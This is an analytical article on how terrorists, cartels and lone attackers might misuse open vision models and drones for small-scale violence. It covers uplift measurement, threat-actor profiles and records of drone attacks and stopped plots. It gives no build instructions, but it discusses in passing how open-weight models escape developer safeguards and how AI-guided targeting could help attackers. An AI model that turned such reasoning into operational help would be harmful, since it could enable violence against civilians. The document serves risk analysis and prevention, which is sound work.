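# Small-Scale Physical Misuse of Open AI and Vision Systems: Threat Actors and Risk Analysis

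## What is small-scale physical misuse, and what is a threat actor model?

Small-scale physical misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of AI to injure people or damage property, on a scale well below what AI laws call catastrophic. The usual example is an attack with a small drone. Non-state armed groups, including the Islamic State, have used commercial drones for violence for almost a decade (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*). These attacks have mostly needed a person to steer the drone, but software can now do some of the steering. Vision models, which find, classify or follow things in images or video, are free to download. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) observes that they run on fairly simple devices, where AI companies cannot see how they are used. Fishman, who once led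 Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects attacks with such software within a few years. He also discloses a commercial interest, as his company sells safety services to AI developers.

A threat actor model is a structured way to work out who would want to use open AI and vision systems for small-scale physical misuse, who could, and what they would do otherwise. These people matter at least as much as the software in determining whether such misuse should worry anyone more than piloted drones already do.

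### Where the term begins and ends

"Small" is relative to the legal definition of catastrophe. Statutes on advanced AI define catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and an attack that kills one person or wrecks one building falls far below those thresholds.

"Physical" excludes harm that stays on computers, such as fraud or stolen data. The two categories overlap awkwardly because a cyberattack can also kill. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures harm in dollars for simplicity but acknowledges that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. Cyber risk analysts already consider those deaths, so it makes sense to leave them to that field.

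"Deliberate" excludes accidents, so a delivery drone that falls onto a pedestrian is a safety failure rather than misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for software. It classifies it as an accident risk when someone retrains a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its safety training.

State weapons are a separate subject, discussed under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its November 2026 review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text that may or may not be binding. The group's earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), is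 based on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A gang that flies a drone at a rival's house in a country at peace is subject to ordinary criminal law.

Misuse by non-state actors (people or groups that do not act as part of a government) can overlap with armed conflict. An insurgent force in a civil war is both a non-state actor and a party to the conflict, so its attacks belong to both subjects. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to target people, and that such weapons may spread beyond war into criminal or terrorist use.

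### Downloaded models and hosted ones

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), are public. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because the developer usually withholds the training data and code. A hosted model stays on a company's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the company can monitor use, update its filters, close accounts or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access as a spectrum with one sharp break, at the point where the weights become public. From then on, the developer has none of these powers and cannot regain them.

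The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, adds that safeguards are easier to remove from open models, though it notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. Most of this debate concerns large general-purpose models. Because the biggest of these take serious computing power and expertise to run and retrain, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. The same reasoning does not extend to vision models, many of which are small and need little computing power. Safeguards also differ for vision models. One that only draws boxes around objects in a picture receives no requests, so it cannot refuse them as a chatbot can.

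Such a model is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. A broader sense, which covers anything with a good intended purpose and a harmful use its developers did not intend, suits this subject better because the harm is often not military. But the term is a weak warning because it applies so widely, including to software that can help a mountain rescue team find people in images and to nearly every component of a modern drone.

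### Who is steering

Devices fall into three groups by how much a person controls them. A person steers a remotely piloted device throughout. In an assisted device, software handles some tasks, such as holding a position or keeping an object in view, and a person controls the rest. An autonomous device selects and acts without a person.

The word "autonomous" can be confusing because aviation regulators and arms negotiators define it differently. In *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot and uses AI to cope with unforeseen events. An automatic drone only follows a route that its operator set beforehand, and a pilot must step in when something unforeseen happens. The UN experts' rolling text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify,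 select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A crop-survey drone might therefore meet EASA's definition but not the UN text's. A drone that flies a fixed route to a fixed point is automatic regardless of the damage it does, and news reports that call it "autonomous" overstate the AI in it.

### Adviser or component

An attacker can use AI as an adviser, by asking a language model for information or plans before acting, or as a component, by running a model inside the device to handle part of its perception, steering or decision-making.

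Writing on terrorism often fails to distinguish AI used as an adviser from AI used as a component. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, for example, puts every case in which a human actor uses AI to enhance an existing threat into a single class, AI as a weapon. Writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin use a finer distinction from design research, between what a technology lets its user do in the physical world (its functional affordance) and what it offers mentally or as information (its cognitive affordance). AI offers a cognitive affordance when used as an adviser and a functional one when used as a component.

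Their conclusion shows why the split matters. They find limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and they regard many of the feared uses as hypothetical. But the material they review is mostly about language models used for propaganda, recruitment, research on targets, and ideas for new methods. It gives decent reason to doubt that chatbots have transformed terrorism, but little reason to think that a vision model in a drone would fail. Likewise, a video of a drone keeping pace with a car doesn't show whether a chatbot could teach a beginner to build such a drone.

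The difference is which difficulty the AI removes. Someone with good advice still has to obtain parts, assemble them, test them and deal with failures. An AI component replaces a pilot's skill during use, though someone must first get it working. Research in biology already separates knowledge from practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for cases where AI raises a novice's practical skill, not just their knowledge, to competence, although its own trial was too small to give statistically significant results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, which seems to apply to machines too.

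Hosted chatbots and models that run on a device also leave different traces. A chatbot's provider may hold a record of the conversation. A model on a device sends no record to a provider, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that such models aren't being used. One attacker may use both, for example by asking a language model for help with code that later runs on the device. An analyst should then count two contributions and look for evidence of each.

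### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with what the actor could do without the AI. The comparison is the hard part. For Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, "without the AI" still means with web search, manuals and every other ordinary tool. They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, and then dividing:

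U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone)

A value of 1 means that the AI added nothing. A risk estimate should include both the ratio and the percentage-point gain, because the ratio alone is easy to misread. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% and a trained team's from 50% to 90%. The novice's U is 5 and the team's is only 1.8, but the novice has gained four percentage points and the team forty.

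When unaided people score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a wholly new capability. Small trials need care, because even if twenty unaided people all fail, their true success rate could still be above one in ten.

This design works well when the AI acts as an adviser. When the AI is a component of a device, the natural comparison is the same device with a human pilot, and the result will depend heavily on which pilot is chosen.

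### What goes into a threat actor model

Uplift depends on who is being helped, and AI developers have been vague about who that is. Zhang searched the published safety policies of twelve developers for descriptions of attackers. One company specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three described no attacker. As a result, two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while starting from different baselines.

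Zhang proposes that evaluators fill in a profile of the threat actor before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The profile has six attributes, each divided into tiers: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small extremist cell might score low on money and infrastructure but high on knowledge and time, a combination that a single label such as "amateur" would hide.

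All six describe capacity. Zhang designed the scheme for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), where lack of capacity rules out most people. It rules out fewer people for drones. Righetti and Boulanin assert that do-it-yourself mobile weapons are "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". They offer no test of the claim, and it may be too strong. But if it is even roughly right, people's motives and alternatives will distinguish attackers from everyone else better than their skills will.

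A model for small-scale misuse therefore needs five elements, the first of which is intent. CREST's *The A-Z of Extremism Risk Assessment* defines intent in extremism casework as the mindset that accompanies a decision to carry out or contribute to a terrorist offence. For criminals and others, the offence will differ. Intent also covers how much harm the actor wants, since Fishman notes that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. A chatbot that feeds someone's grievance affects that person's intent, and is neither an adviser nor a component in the sense above.

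Skill includes the ability to use both AI and tools. An actor can get some of it from others, for example by running a model that a more capable team has altered and republished. Resources are money, equipment, helpers and time. Opportunity is access to a place at a time when an attack could work, which depends on both the attacker and the defences there.

Technical writing omits the actor's alternatives more often than any other element of a threat actor model. The CTC Sentinel article argues that terrorists still tend to choose methods that are cheap, easy and at hand, and that recent attackers have often used knives and vehicles. An attacker who uses a drone but would otherwise have used a car is substituting one method for another, so the number of attacks has not gone up.

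The finished model supplies the inputs to a risk estimate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which deals with catastrophic terrorism, uses a standard form that works at any scale:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

Intent and alternatives mainly affect whether an actor attempts misuse, and skill, resources and opportunity mainly affect whether the attempt succeeds. The drivers of severity are less obvious. Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reports research in which larger and more experienced organisations killed more people because they attacked more often, while the deadliness of a single attack did not depend on size or experience.

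### Three cases

A man who plans to fly a drone into a crowd by remote control, without using AI at any stage, is plotting violence with a dual-use machine but not misusing AI. His case is the baseline for measuring any uplift from AI. The stabilising software in ordinary drones should not count as AI here, because the category would then include almost every drone flight and be useless.

Suppose a group asks a chatbot why a mechanism keeps jamming, intending to use the repaired device to hurt someone. The AI is acting as an adviser, and the case falls within the definition because of the group's purpose, even though a farmer could ask the same question. The conversation proves that the group used AI, but not that it gained any uplift, since a repair manual might give the same answer. The conversation also doesn't establish the degree of control, since the device may contain no software.

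A device that uses a model to follow a person without a pilot has AI as a component. Whether it is assisted or autonomous depends on whether a human or the machine chose the person. The device is assisted if someone picks out a figure on a screen and the software keeps that figure in view. If someone supplies a description and the machine selects whoever fits and then acts, it is autonomous under the rolling text, even though a human set the description. Following a person does not in itself cause injury. Hobbyists use the same function to film themselves cycling. A stalker could use it to watch a victim, which may well be a crime but becomes physical misuse only when somebody uses the device to cause injury or damage.

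## Which actors might build such devices?

Large criminal organisations and armed groups that hold territory are the most capable of building a device with AI as a component, because they have money, staff and somewhere to experiment. Small cells and lone attackers have less of all three, and most of their known drone plots have failed. Even actors who could build such a device may not choose to, because all of these actors already have cheaper and more familiar ways to hurt people.

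Most of these actors may not need to build much. Ackerman (2016) compared case studies of violent groups that had attempted complex engineering and found that some had managed impressive feats, though none could count on success. In *Designing Danger*, Rivinius (2016) writes that such groups take on these projects when their circumstances change, their existing technology can't cope, and they can't get a replacement from outside. These conditions arguably drove the Provisional IRA, the Colombian guerrillas of the FARC and the Mexican cartel Los Zetas to do so. Drones are on sale and vision models are free to download, so few actors need to engineer either from scratch, though they still have to combine and adapt them.

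Ackerman also identified five traits that seemed to help groups succeed: a taste for risk, resources they can commit for a long time, a specialised unit working somewhere fairly safe, persistence after setbacks, and expertise they have or can easily get. He offers these as hypotheses. They come from studies of organisations, so they apply less well to individuals.

### Six kinds of actor

Armed groups that hold territory want to defeat their enemies and control the people they rule. Territory gives them a place to test devices and fail without an immediate police raid. *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt* (Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, 2022) found in historical case studies that violent groups adapt most in their first five years. To slow this adaptation, it recommends limiting the groups' access to military equipment and their ability to seize and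 hold terrain.

The Islamic State was very tolerant of failure while it held cities. Broekaert and Clarke recount in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that it made its vehicle bombs steadily deadlier through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Even a well-funded group may therefore depend on a few skilled people. Such a group also has many alternatives, including guns, artillery, suicide bombers and drones with human pilots.

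Criminal organisations want profit and control. According to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future*, Mexican groups first used drones to watch police, rivals and local populations, and criminal groups will use them to work over longer distances with fewer people. NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research centre, analysed public information on armed drone incidents attributed to Mexican cartels from 2021 through 2025. The most frequent targets were civilians, community defence forces and rival groups (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Attacks on police and soldiers were rarer but seemed to be increasing. The data include 136 incidents by unidentified groups, so nobody can say with much confidence which organisations are most active.

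These organisations can buy the drones and learn the skills they lack. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) describes cartels as treating drones as commodities, which suggests that losing one matters little to them. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, cites reports in *How Drone Warfare in Ukraine Can Translate to Organized Crime* (2025) that a Mexican cartel member went to Ukraine to learn to pilot drones in combat. Greater Belize Media reports that Paddy Ginn of the same network sees a shift from experiments to "structured and repeatable operational use". But an organisation that has pilots and gunmen will want AI only if it does something they can't, or does it more cheaply.

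Small ideological cells usually want fear and publicity. Their members can divide the work, and one with technical training may be enough. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes a Belgian plot whose suspects included a cybersecurity student. However, cells have little money and nowhere safe to practise. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that extensive experimentation exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration. A failed test that a large organisation could absorb may put a four-person cell in prison. Guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs need less rehearsal.

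Lone attackers may share a cell's ideology but must supply all the skill and money themselves. They have no accomplice to betray them, which may give them more time, but also nobody to notice their mistakes. Dass sees growing intent to use drones among lone actors, although most of their plots have not materialised. CSIS attributes many failures of untrained attackers to stress, inexperience and poor logistics, which better software would not fix. Some lone attackers want destruction for its own sake. The FBI calls them "nihilistic violent extremists", and many have no supporters whose opinion might restrain them.

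People whom a state hires or directs are still non-state actors, but they may only want to be paid, while the sponsor has a political aim. The sponsor can provide money, training and a safe place for tests, so its agents could in principle be the most capable actors considered here, but there is little evidence about them. CSIS argues that state sponsors generally prefer deniable, limited actions, and may hesitate to give proxies advanced AI because the proxies could develop unwanted abilities. Sponsors can tolerate a device failing but not investigators tracing it back to them. According to Dass, an alleged Hezbollah cell that Kuwait arrested in March 2026 had at least half a dozen small, ordinary commercial drones.

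The least studied group is people with a personal grievance, for example against a former partner, an employer or a neighbour. They want to harm a particular person or place and have no cause to publicise. NCITE's data cover cartels and Dass's cases are ideological, so neither would include a man who used a drone against his former wife. Presumably, most have little money or relevant skill, and a failed first attempt would bring in the police. They also tend to have simpler means available. An engineer with a grudge would be an exception, and no source gives a way to estimate how many such engineers there are.

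The ratings below are rough judgements from this evidence, and those for state-directed and aggrieved people are the least certain.

| Actor | Intent | Skill | Money | Time to test | Tolerance of failure | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group with territory | Defeat enemies, control people | Moderate to high, in few hands | High | Long, while it holds ground | High | Guns, artillery, bombs, piloted drones |
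| Criminal organisation | Profit, control | Moderate, can buy more | High | Long where police are weak | High for equipment | Gunmen, piloted drones |
| Small ideological cell | Fear, publicity | Low to moderate | Low | Short, testing risks exposure | Low | Guns, vehicles, bombs |
| Lone attacker | Fear, publicity or destruction | Usually low | Low | Varies, without help | Low | Knives, vehicles, guns |
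| State-directed person | Sponsor's aims, often pay | Varies with sponsor | Moderate to high | Long with sponsor, short in the field | Low if failure exposes sponsor | Sabotage, cyberattack, conventional violence |
| Aggrieved person | Harm to one person or place | Usually low | Low | Varies | Low | Whatever is at hand |

### Cronin's theory of diffusion

These actors invent little. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin tries to explain which inventions reach them. She divides technological revolutions into closed and open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the nuclear one, the technology is expensive, requires rare expertise and stays behind security clearances. It "proliferates", and governments can track its spread. In an open revolution, companies sell the technology to anyone and design it so that untrained people can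 use it and tinker with it. It "diffuses", as the telegraph and the car did.

More people handle the technology in an open revolution. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* lists four kinds of user: professionals, "prosumers" (consumers with near-professional skill), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. The term "dual-use" implies only two. With so many people experimenting and combining technologies, some will find uses that the inventors never considered, and a few of those uses will be violent.

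Cronin's main precedent is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. The public could buy it easily, and a wave of bombings by anarchists and others reached every continent except Antarctica. Her data contain 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks. This is consistent with weapons spreading through ordinary trade, but the distances alone don't prove that supply caused the attacks, because factories and anarchists may both have clustered in industrial regions.

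The Kalashnikov rifle complicates the theory. Stiles (2023) explains in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* that Cronin classes it as the product of a closed revolution because it was a Soviet army weapon, yet it became the most widely distributed firearm in history. A closed origin can delay diffusion without preventing it. Stiles also notes that violent groups can't afford to develop complex technology, so they tend to acquire second- or third-wave products rather than the newest ones.

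Consumer drones and open-weight vision models fit the open pattern well, and the theory predicts that both will reach violent people, but not how many will use them or when. Cronin accepts that most terrorist attacks still rely on familiar tools. She thinks private actors can now do things that once took an army, less competently but still "good enough to kill".

### Fishman's argument on imprecise targeting

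Fishman has a similar idea of what is good enough, and applies it to AI. His argument has five premises:

1. Weapons that choose their own targets have three practical problems. They are imprecise, they waste money and effort when they fail, and destroying the wrong target has political, social and moral costs.
2. These problems restrain states more than terrorists. Terrorist groups have often accepted imprecise weapons, because they are willing to attack poorly defended targets and use cheap munitions.
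3. An actor with lower standards can use a weaker model. Open vision models can already make crude visual distinctions that would not satisfy most armies but would be enough for some terrorist groups.
4. Such models are free and outside their developers' control.
5. Civilian places lack much of the concealment and countermeasures common at the front in Ukraine, so a system that struggles there might work elsewhere.

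Fishman concludes that access to AI is no longer the main obstacle for such groups. The ability to adopt and deploy it now matters more, and he thinks terrorists have an advantage over states in doing so, at least with rudimentary systems.

The fourth premise is the strongest. The second is harder to accept as it stands, because an actor who doesn't care who gets hurt could use an ordinary bomb and has little use for a vision model. The argument requires a group that cares whom it hits but will tolerate many mistakes. Fishman seems to have such groups in mind, since he expects the important change to be that AI weapons can deliver destruction "discriminately". But groups that choose their victims often do so to keep their supporters, and they lose support when they hit the wrong people. The nihilists have no such support to lose, but many of them are individuals with few resources.

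Even when the munitions are cheap, a failed project wastes months of somebody's work and risks their arrest during testing. This may be trivial for a cartel, but for a lone attacker it could matter more than the money spent.

Fishman recommends that firms hosting open models create teams to track abuse, which would presumably be good for his company, Cinder. This commercial interest is a reason to check his premises, but not to dismiss them. Broekaert and Clarke, who are much more sceptical about AI and terrorism, quote his passage on imprecise targeting with approval. Fishman wrote most of the article in late 2024, so it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on recent cases.

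### How quickly do violent groups innovate?

Even if a weak model is good enough, a group still has to choose to use it. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) called violent non-state actors "deadly early adopters". CSIS takes nearly the opposite view, that terrorist groups are usually conservative because they are short of money and under pressure. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce resources, embarrasses the group and may expose its members. The old weapons also work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. That is good evidence that groups stick with familiar weapons, though most of those attacks predate today's AI models.

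Broekaert and Clarke add that innovation takes tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Adoption therefore tends to go through four phases. Early attempts are flawed. Groups then refine their methods while the commercial product also improves. Next comes a breakthrough, and use rises sharply. Finally, the authorities respond and each side adapts to the other.

Broekaert and Clarke looked for signs of this process in the Islamic State's online networks and found mostly talk. Supporters suggested using chatbots to write code for armed drones, but nobody shared working results in the channels the two could see. Private channels may have held more. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Khorasan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice was naive, and included asking a chatbot for ideas for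 a modest-fashion business.

Fishman's best reply is that a delay in adoption does not rule out adoption later. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda and its associates were neglecting social media, and by 2010 these groups were adopting it in earnest. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the absence of cases. It is a weaker guide to how long the delay will last, because a social media account is free and a failed post can be replaced in a minute, while a device that fails in the field is harder to replace.

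Drones are a better precedent for his side, since groups had to obtain, modify and test physical machines. Broekaert and Clarke quote Gartenstein-Ross admitting that he and many other analysts dismissed early concerns about them. They assumed that terrorists would try to copy large American military drones, which US air power could easily shoot down. The Islamic State adapted small ones instead. An analyst who asks whether a terrorist group could match a modern army's autonomous weapons may be making the same mistake.

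AI could also shorten the delay. Fishman argues that it turns non-engineers into builders, and CSIS accepts that it lets less-trained people do work once reserved for experts. Drawing on the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, Broekaert and Clarke note that terrorists have to divide their time between staying hidden and planning attacks. They suggest that a chatbot might ease this trade-off by replacing risky conversations with other people.

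The sceptics' best argument is that groups which adopt a technology often stop at the simplest version that works. The Islamic State succeeded with small drones because it chose a modest technology, and the same preference could lead a group to keep human pilots. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that terrorists may find simple one-way attack drones more efficient than AI-assisted ones. They don't rule out AI-assisted drones, and they expect some Islamic State affiliates to adapt selected open-source tools.

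The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both expect violent groups to use AI more, and they differ mainly on how soon and how much it will matter. The sceptics are more convincing about beginners, who face every difficulty at once. Fishman's case is stronger for organisations with working drone programmes, because they could add a vision model and go back to pilots if it performs poorly.

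### Motive and engineering skill together

An organisation can combine one person's motive with another's skill, but a lone attacker or an aggrieved person needs both. The best-known data on people with both come from *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, for which Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found the subject of study for 178 members, of whom 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with an average of about 18% of male students in the countries they could compare. Missing data don't explain the difference, because even if nobody with an unknown subject was an engineer, engineers would still make up 19% of the list, against about 3.5% of working men in those countries.

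This is less alarming than it sounds, because it gives the share of militants who are engineers. Estimating risk requires the share of engineers who become militants, which must be tiny. The pattern also varies with ideology. Gambetta and Hertog looked at extremists with known higher education and found no engineers among 17 members of West Germany's left-wing Red Army Faction, but six among 29 right-wing extremists in Germany and Austria.

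The Western figures are much weaker. Gambetta and Hertog listed 265 Islamist extremists whom Western authorities had linked to attacks or plots in the West, but found a degree subject for only 22, of whom 13 had studied engineering. Those 13 are 59% of those with a known degree subject and 5% of the whole list. Gambetta and Hertog suspect that most people with no recorded education hadn't gone to university, which would put the true share of engineers much closer to 5%.

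An engineering degree is also a poor measure of the relevant skill, since a civil engineer may know nothing about drones or vision models. The groups also do not seem to have recruited engineers to build things. Gambetta and Hertog think a combination of frustrated career prospects and mindset better explains the engineers' involvement. Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009) records Hertog's view that cognitive factors may matter more than recruitment for technical skills, and Professional Engineering reports that the later research found no evidence for the skills explanation.

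More recent evidence is limited to a handful of cases. Besides the Belgian student, Dass describes an engineering PhD student in Britain who built a prototype drone for the Islamic State. The authorities stopped both plots. Skill doesn't ensure success, even in a large group. According to CSIS, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons, had many scientists and engineers but achieved only limited weaponisation.

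The combination of motive and skill therefore appears to be rare, but these sources don't include a rate. Most known cases come from arrests, which may over-represent careless people, and reporters may be more likely to mention a suspect's field of study when it is technical. Nobody has counted the capable people who considered building such a device but gave up or used a gun instead.

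## What have violent actors done with drones so far?

Armed groups have carried out well over a thousand drone attacks, mostly in Middle Eastern wars. In countries at peace, most recorded cases are plots that police stopped. None of the best-documented cases is a confirmed attack in which a non-state actor's drone chose its own target, although the records are poorly suited to identifying such attacks.

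### Attacks in conflict zones

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 incidents from 2006 through 2023 in which violent non-state actors attacked with armed drones. Haugstvedt found the incidents through news alerts, the Global Terrorism Database, an online conflict map, weekly searches and social media. Haugstvedt also used one analyst's collection of Islamic State drone attacks, which may make that group's record more complete than others'.

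Haugstvedt included only incidents with verifiable details such as date, place and target, which excludes many reported incidents. The dataset has 22 incidents in Mexico, while official Mexican statements give a much higher number but lack these details. Some drone counts are also rough, because Haugstvedt entered two whenever a report mentioned drones in the plural without giving a number.

The first attack in the data was in 2006, when Hezbollah sent three armed drones towards Israel from Lebanon and Israeli jets shot them all down. The next came eight years later. Since then, the yearly total has risen and fallen with particular battles. It reached a high in 2017, when the Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa, and a new high in 2023, with attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis of Yemen and militias aligned with Iran. About 91% of incidents happened in the Middle East and North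 Africa. The Houthis (431 incidents) and the Islamic State (257) account for 61% of all incidents.

Many of these drones were very different from consumer models. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, describes the Houthis' long-range drone programme, which had technical help from Iran. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the incidents in Haugstvedt's data. Closer precedents for small-scale misuse are the Islamic State's adapted consumer drones and the more than 100 modified commercial drones that Hamas used in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The largest single attack in Haugstvedt's data involved 17 drones, so the dataset must either count the Hamas attack as several incidents or leave out part of it.

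Of the attacks, 50.8% reached their target, defenders intercepted 37.3%, and the result of the rest is unknown. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, the intercepted share was 21%. Defences may have improved since then, but the Houthis also began attacking ships in the Red Sea, where navies shoot drones down and often announce it.

The roughly 620 attacks with casualty figures killed 494 people and injured 868, an average of 0.79 deaths per attack. Two attacks that combined drones with missiles, on a Yemeni military compound in 2020 and a Syrian military college in 2023, caused 200 of the deaths. Without them, the average falls to 0.47. Even this is probably too high for drones alone, since many of the other attacks also used rockets or missiles.

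Haugstvedt concludes that these groups choose their targets deliberately and do not generally seek mass casualties. Military targets make up 50.5% of the incidents, down from 57% in the 2020 study. The decline is mostly due to a rise in the share of incidents with an unknown target, from 16.8% to 24.6%. The target is usually unknown because the drone was shot down before it arrived. Among incidents with a known target, the military share hardly changed, from 69% to 67%.

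This is some evidence against Fishman's premise that terrorists can accept imprecise weapons because they attack poorly defended targets. But the groups Haugstvedt studied were mostly fighting armies. A cell in a European city would have different targets and probably different standards for its weapons.

### The spread to West Africa, and rival counts

Because Haugstvedt's data end in 2023, they miss most of the spread to West Africa. In 2025 and 2026, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, used armed drones against soldiers and pro-government militias in Mali and Burkina Faso. The Islamic State's West Africa Province used them against army bases in north-eastern Nigeria. Both groups were already fighting insurgencies that would have continued without drones.

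The number of drone attacks recorded depends on the counting rule. ACLED (2026), which records political violence worldwide, classifies an event as an air or drone strike only if it involved no other kind of engagement. If gunmen storm a base while drones attack it from above, ACLED puts the event in a higher-priority category and leaves it out of the strike total. The strike category also includes attacks by ordinary aircraft. A count of strikes will therefore understate how often groups use drones if they use them mainly to support raids.

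GTTAC, a centre that compiles terrorism statistics for the US government, counts 810 drone attacks by non-state groups in data up to 2024, with an estimated 1,300 deaths and 1,500 injuries. That is fewer attacks than Haugstvedt found but more than twice as many deaths. GTTAC uses a different definition, which covers only acts that fall outside international humanitarian law and that seem intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience, so it presumably leaves out many attacks on soldiers.

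*What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a third count, a public map of small-drone attacks on civilians, which have become "exponentially more common since early 2024". The map includes attacks by states, so its growth partly reflects the Russian army's attacks in Ukraine. These projects differ in scope, so their totals are not comparable. But Haugstvedt and GTTAC both find a sharp rise in non-state attacks in 2023 despite using different definitions, so the rise in conflict zones is unlikely to be an artifact of one method.

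### Plots in countries at peace

No dataset of similar quality covers countries at peace, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Most of the cases below come from Paterson and Khalil and from Dass. The Australian Federal Police funded the project behind the Lowy brief and made the Queensland arrests that it cites, which is a reason to check its stronger claims. The most recent case comes from the Associated Press report by Smyth and Tucker (2026), *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House*.

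| Case | Alleged or proven plan | Result | Latest known legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011 | Explosive drones against the Pentagon and Capitol | Stopped | Guilty plea, 17-year sentence |
| Caracas, 2018 | Explosive drones against President Maduro | Carried out, failed | Convictions in Venezuela |
| Britain, 2023 | Drone for Islamic State fighters abroad | Stopped | Life sentence |
| Arizona, 2024 | Explosive drone against a Pride parade | Stopped | Arrest of a teenager |
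| Tennessee, 2024 | Explosive drone against a power station | Stopped | Guilty plea |
| Michigan, 2025 | Shooting at a military base after drone surveillance | Stopped | Criminal charges |
| Belgium, 2025 | Drone attack on the prime minister and other politicians | Stopped | Arrests |
| Queensland, 2025 | Unclear; police found one armed drone | Stopped | Seven arrests |
| White House, 2026 | Drones and gunfire at a cage-fighting show | Stopped | Eight men indicted |

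The Tennessee case is among the best established. Skyler Philippi, whom Dass describes as influenced by accelerationism (the belief that violence can hasten society's collapse), was preparing to launch the drone when authorities arrested him. He pleaded guilty in September 2025, which establishes his intent but not whether the attack would have worked.

The Belgian and Queensland cases rest on what the authorities have said so far. In Belgium, investigators allege that a drone was meant to carry a "load" and that the suspects made parts with a 3D printer. In Queensland, police arrested seven people in November 2025 and found 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and one drone fitted with an explosive device. Paterson and Khalil describe the Queensland case in one place as a plot to use an armed drone, but elsewhere they only list what the suspects possessed. They name no target.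 A careful researcher would record possession separately from a planned attack.

The White House case is the largest by number of defendants. According to Smyth and Tucker, one of the men told investigators that the group meant to attack a UFC cage-fighting show in June 2026 with explosive drones, then shoot people as they fled. Investigators learned of the threat four days before the event. In July, a grand jury in Ohio indicted eight men on charges of conspiring to murder and to support terrorists. It is unclear from court records how close the group came to being able to carry out the attack.

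The British case belongs partly to each half of the record, because the engineering student, Mohamad Al Bared, worked on his prototype in Britain but intended it for a conflict zone. In Iraq in 2021, by contrast, insurgents used battlefield weapons for an assassination attempt, attacking the home of the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, with explosive drones. He survived.

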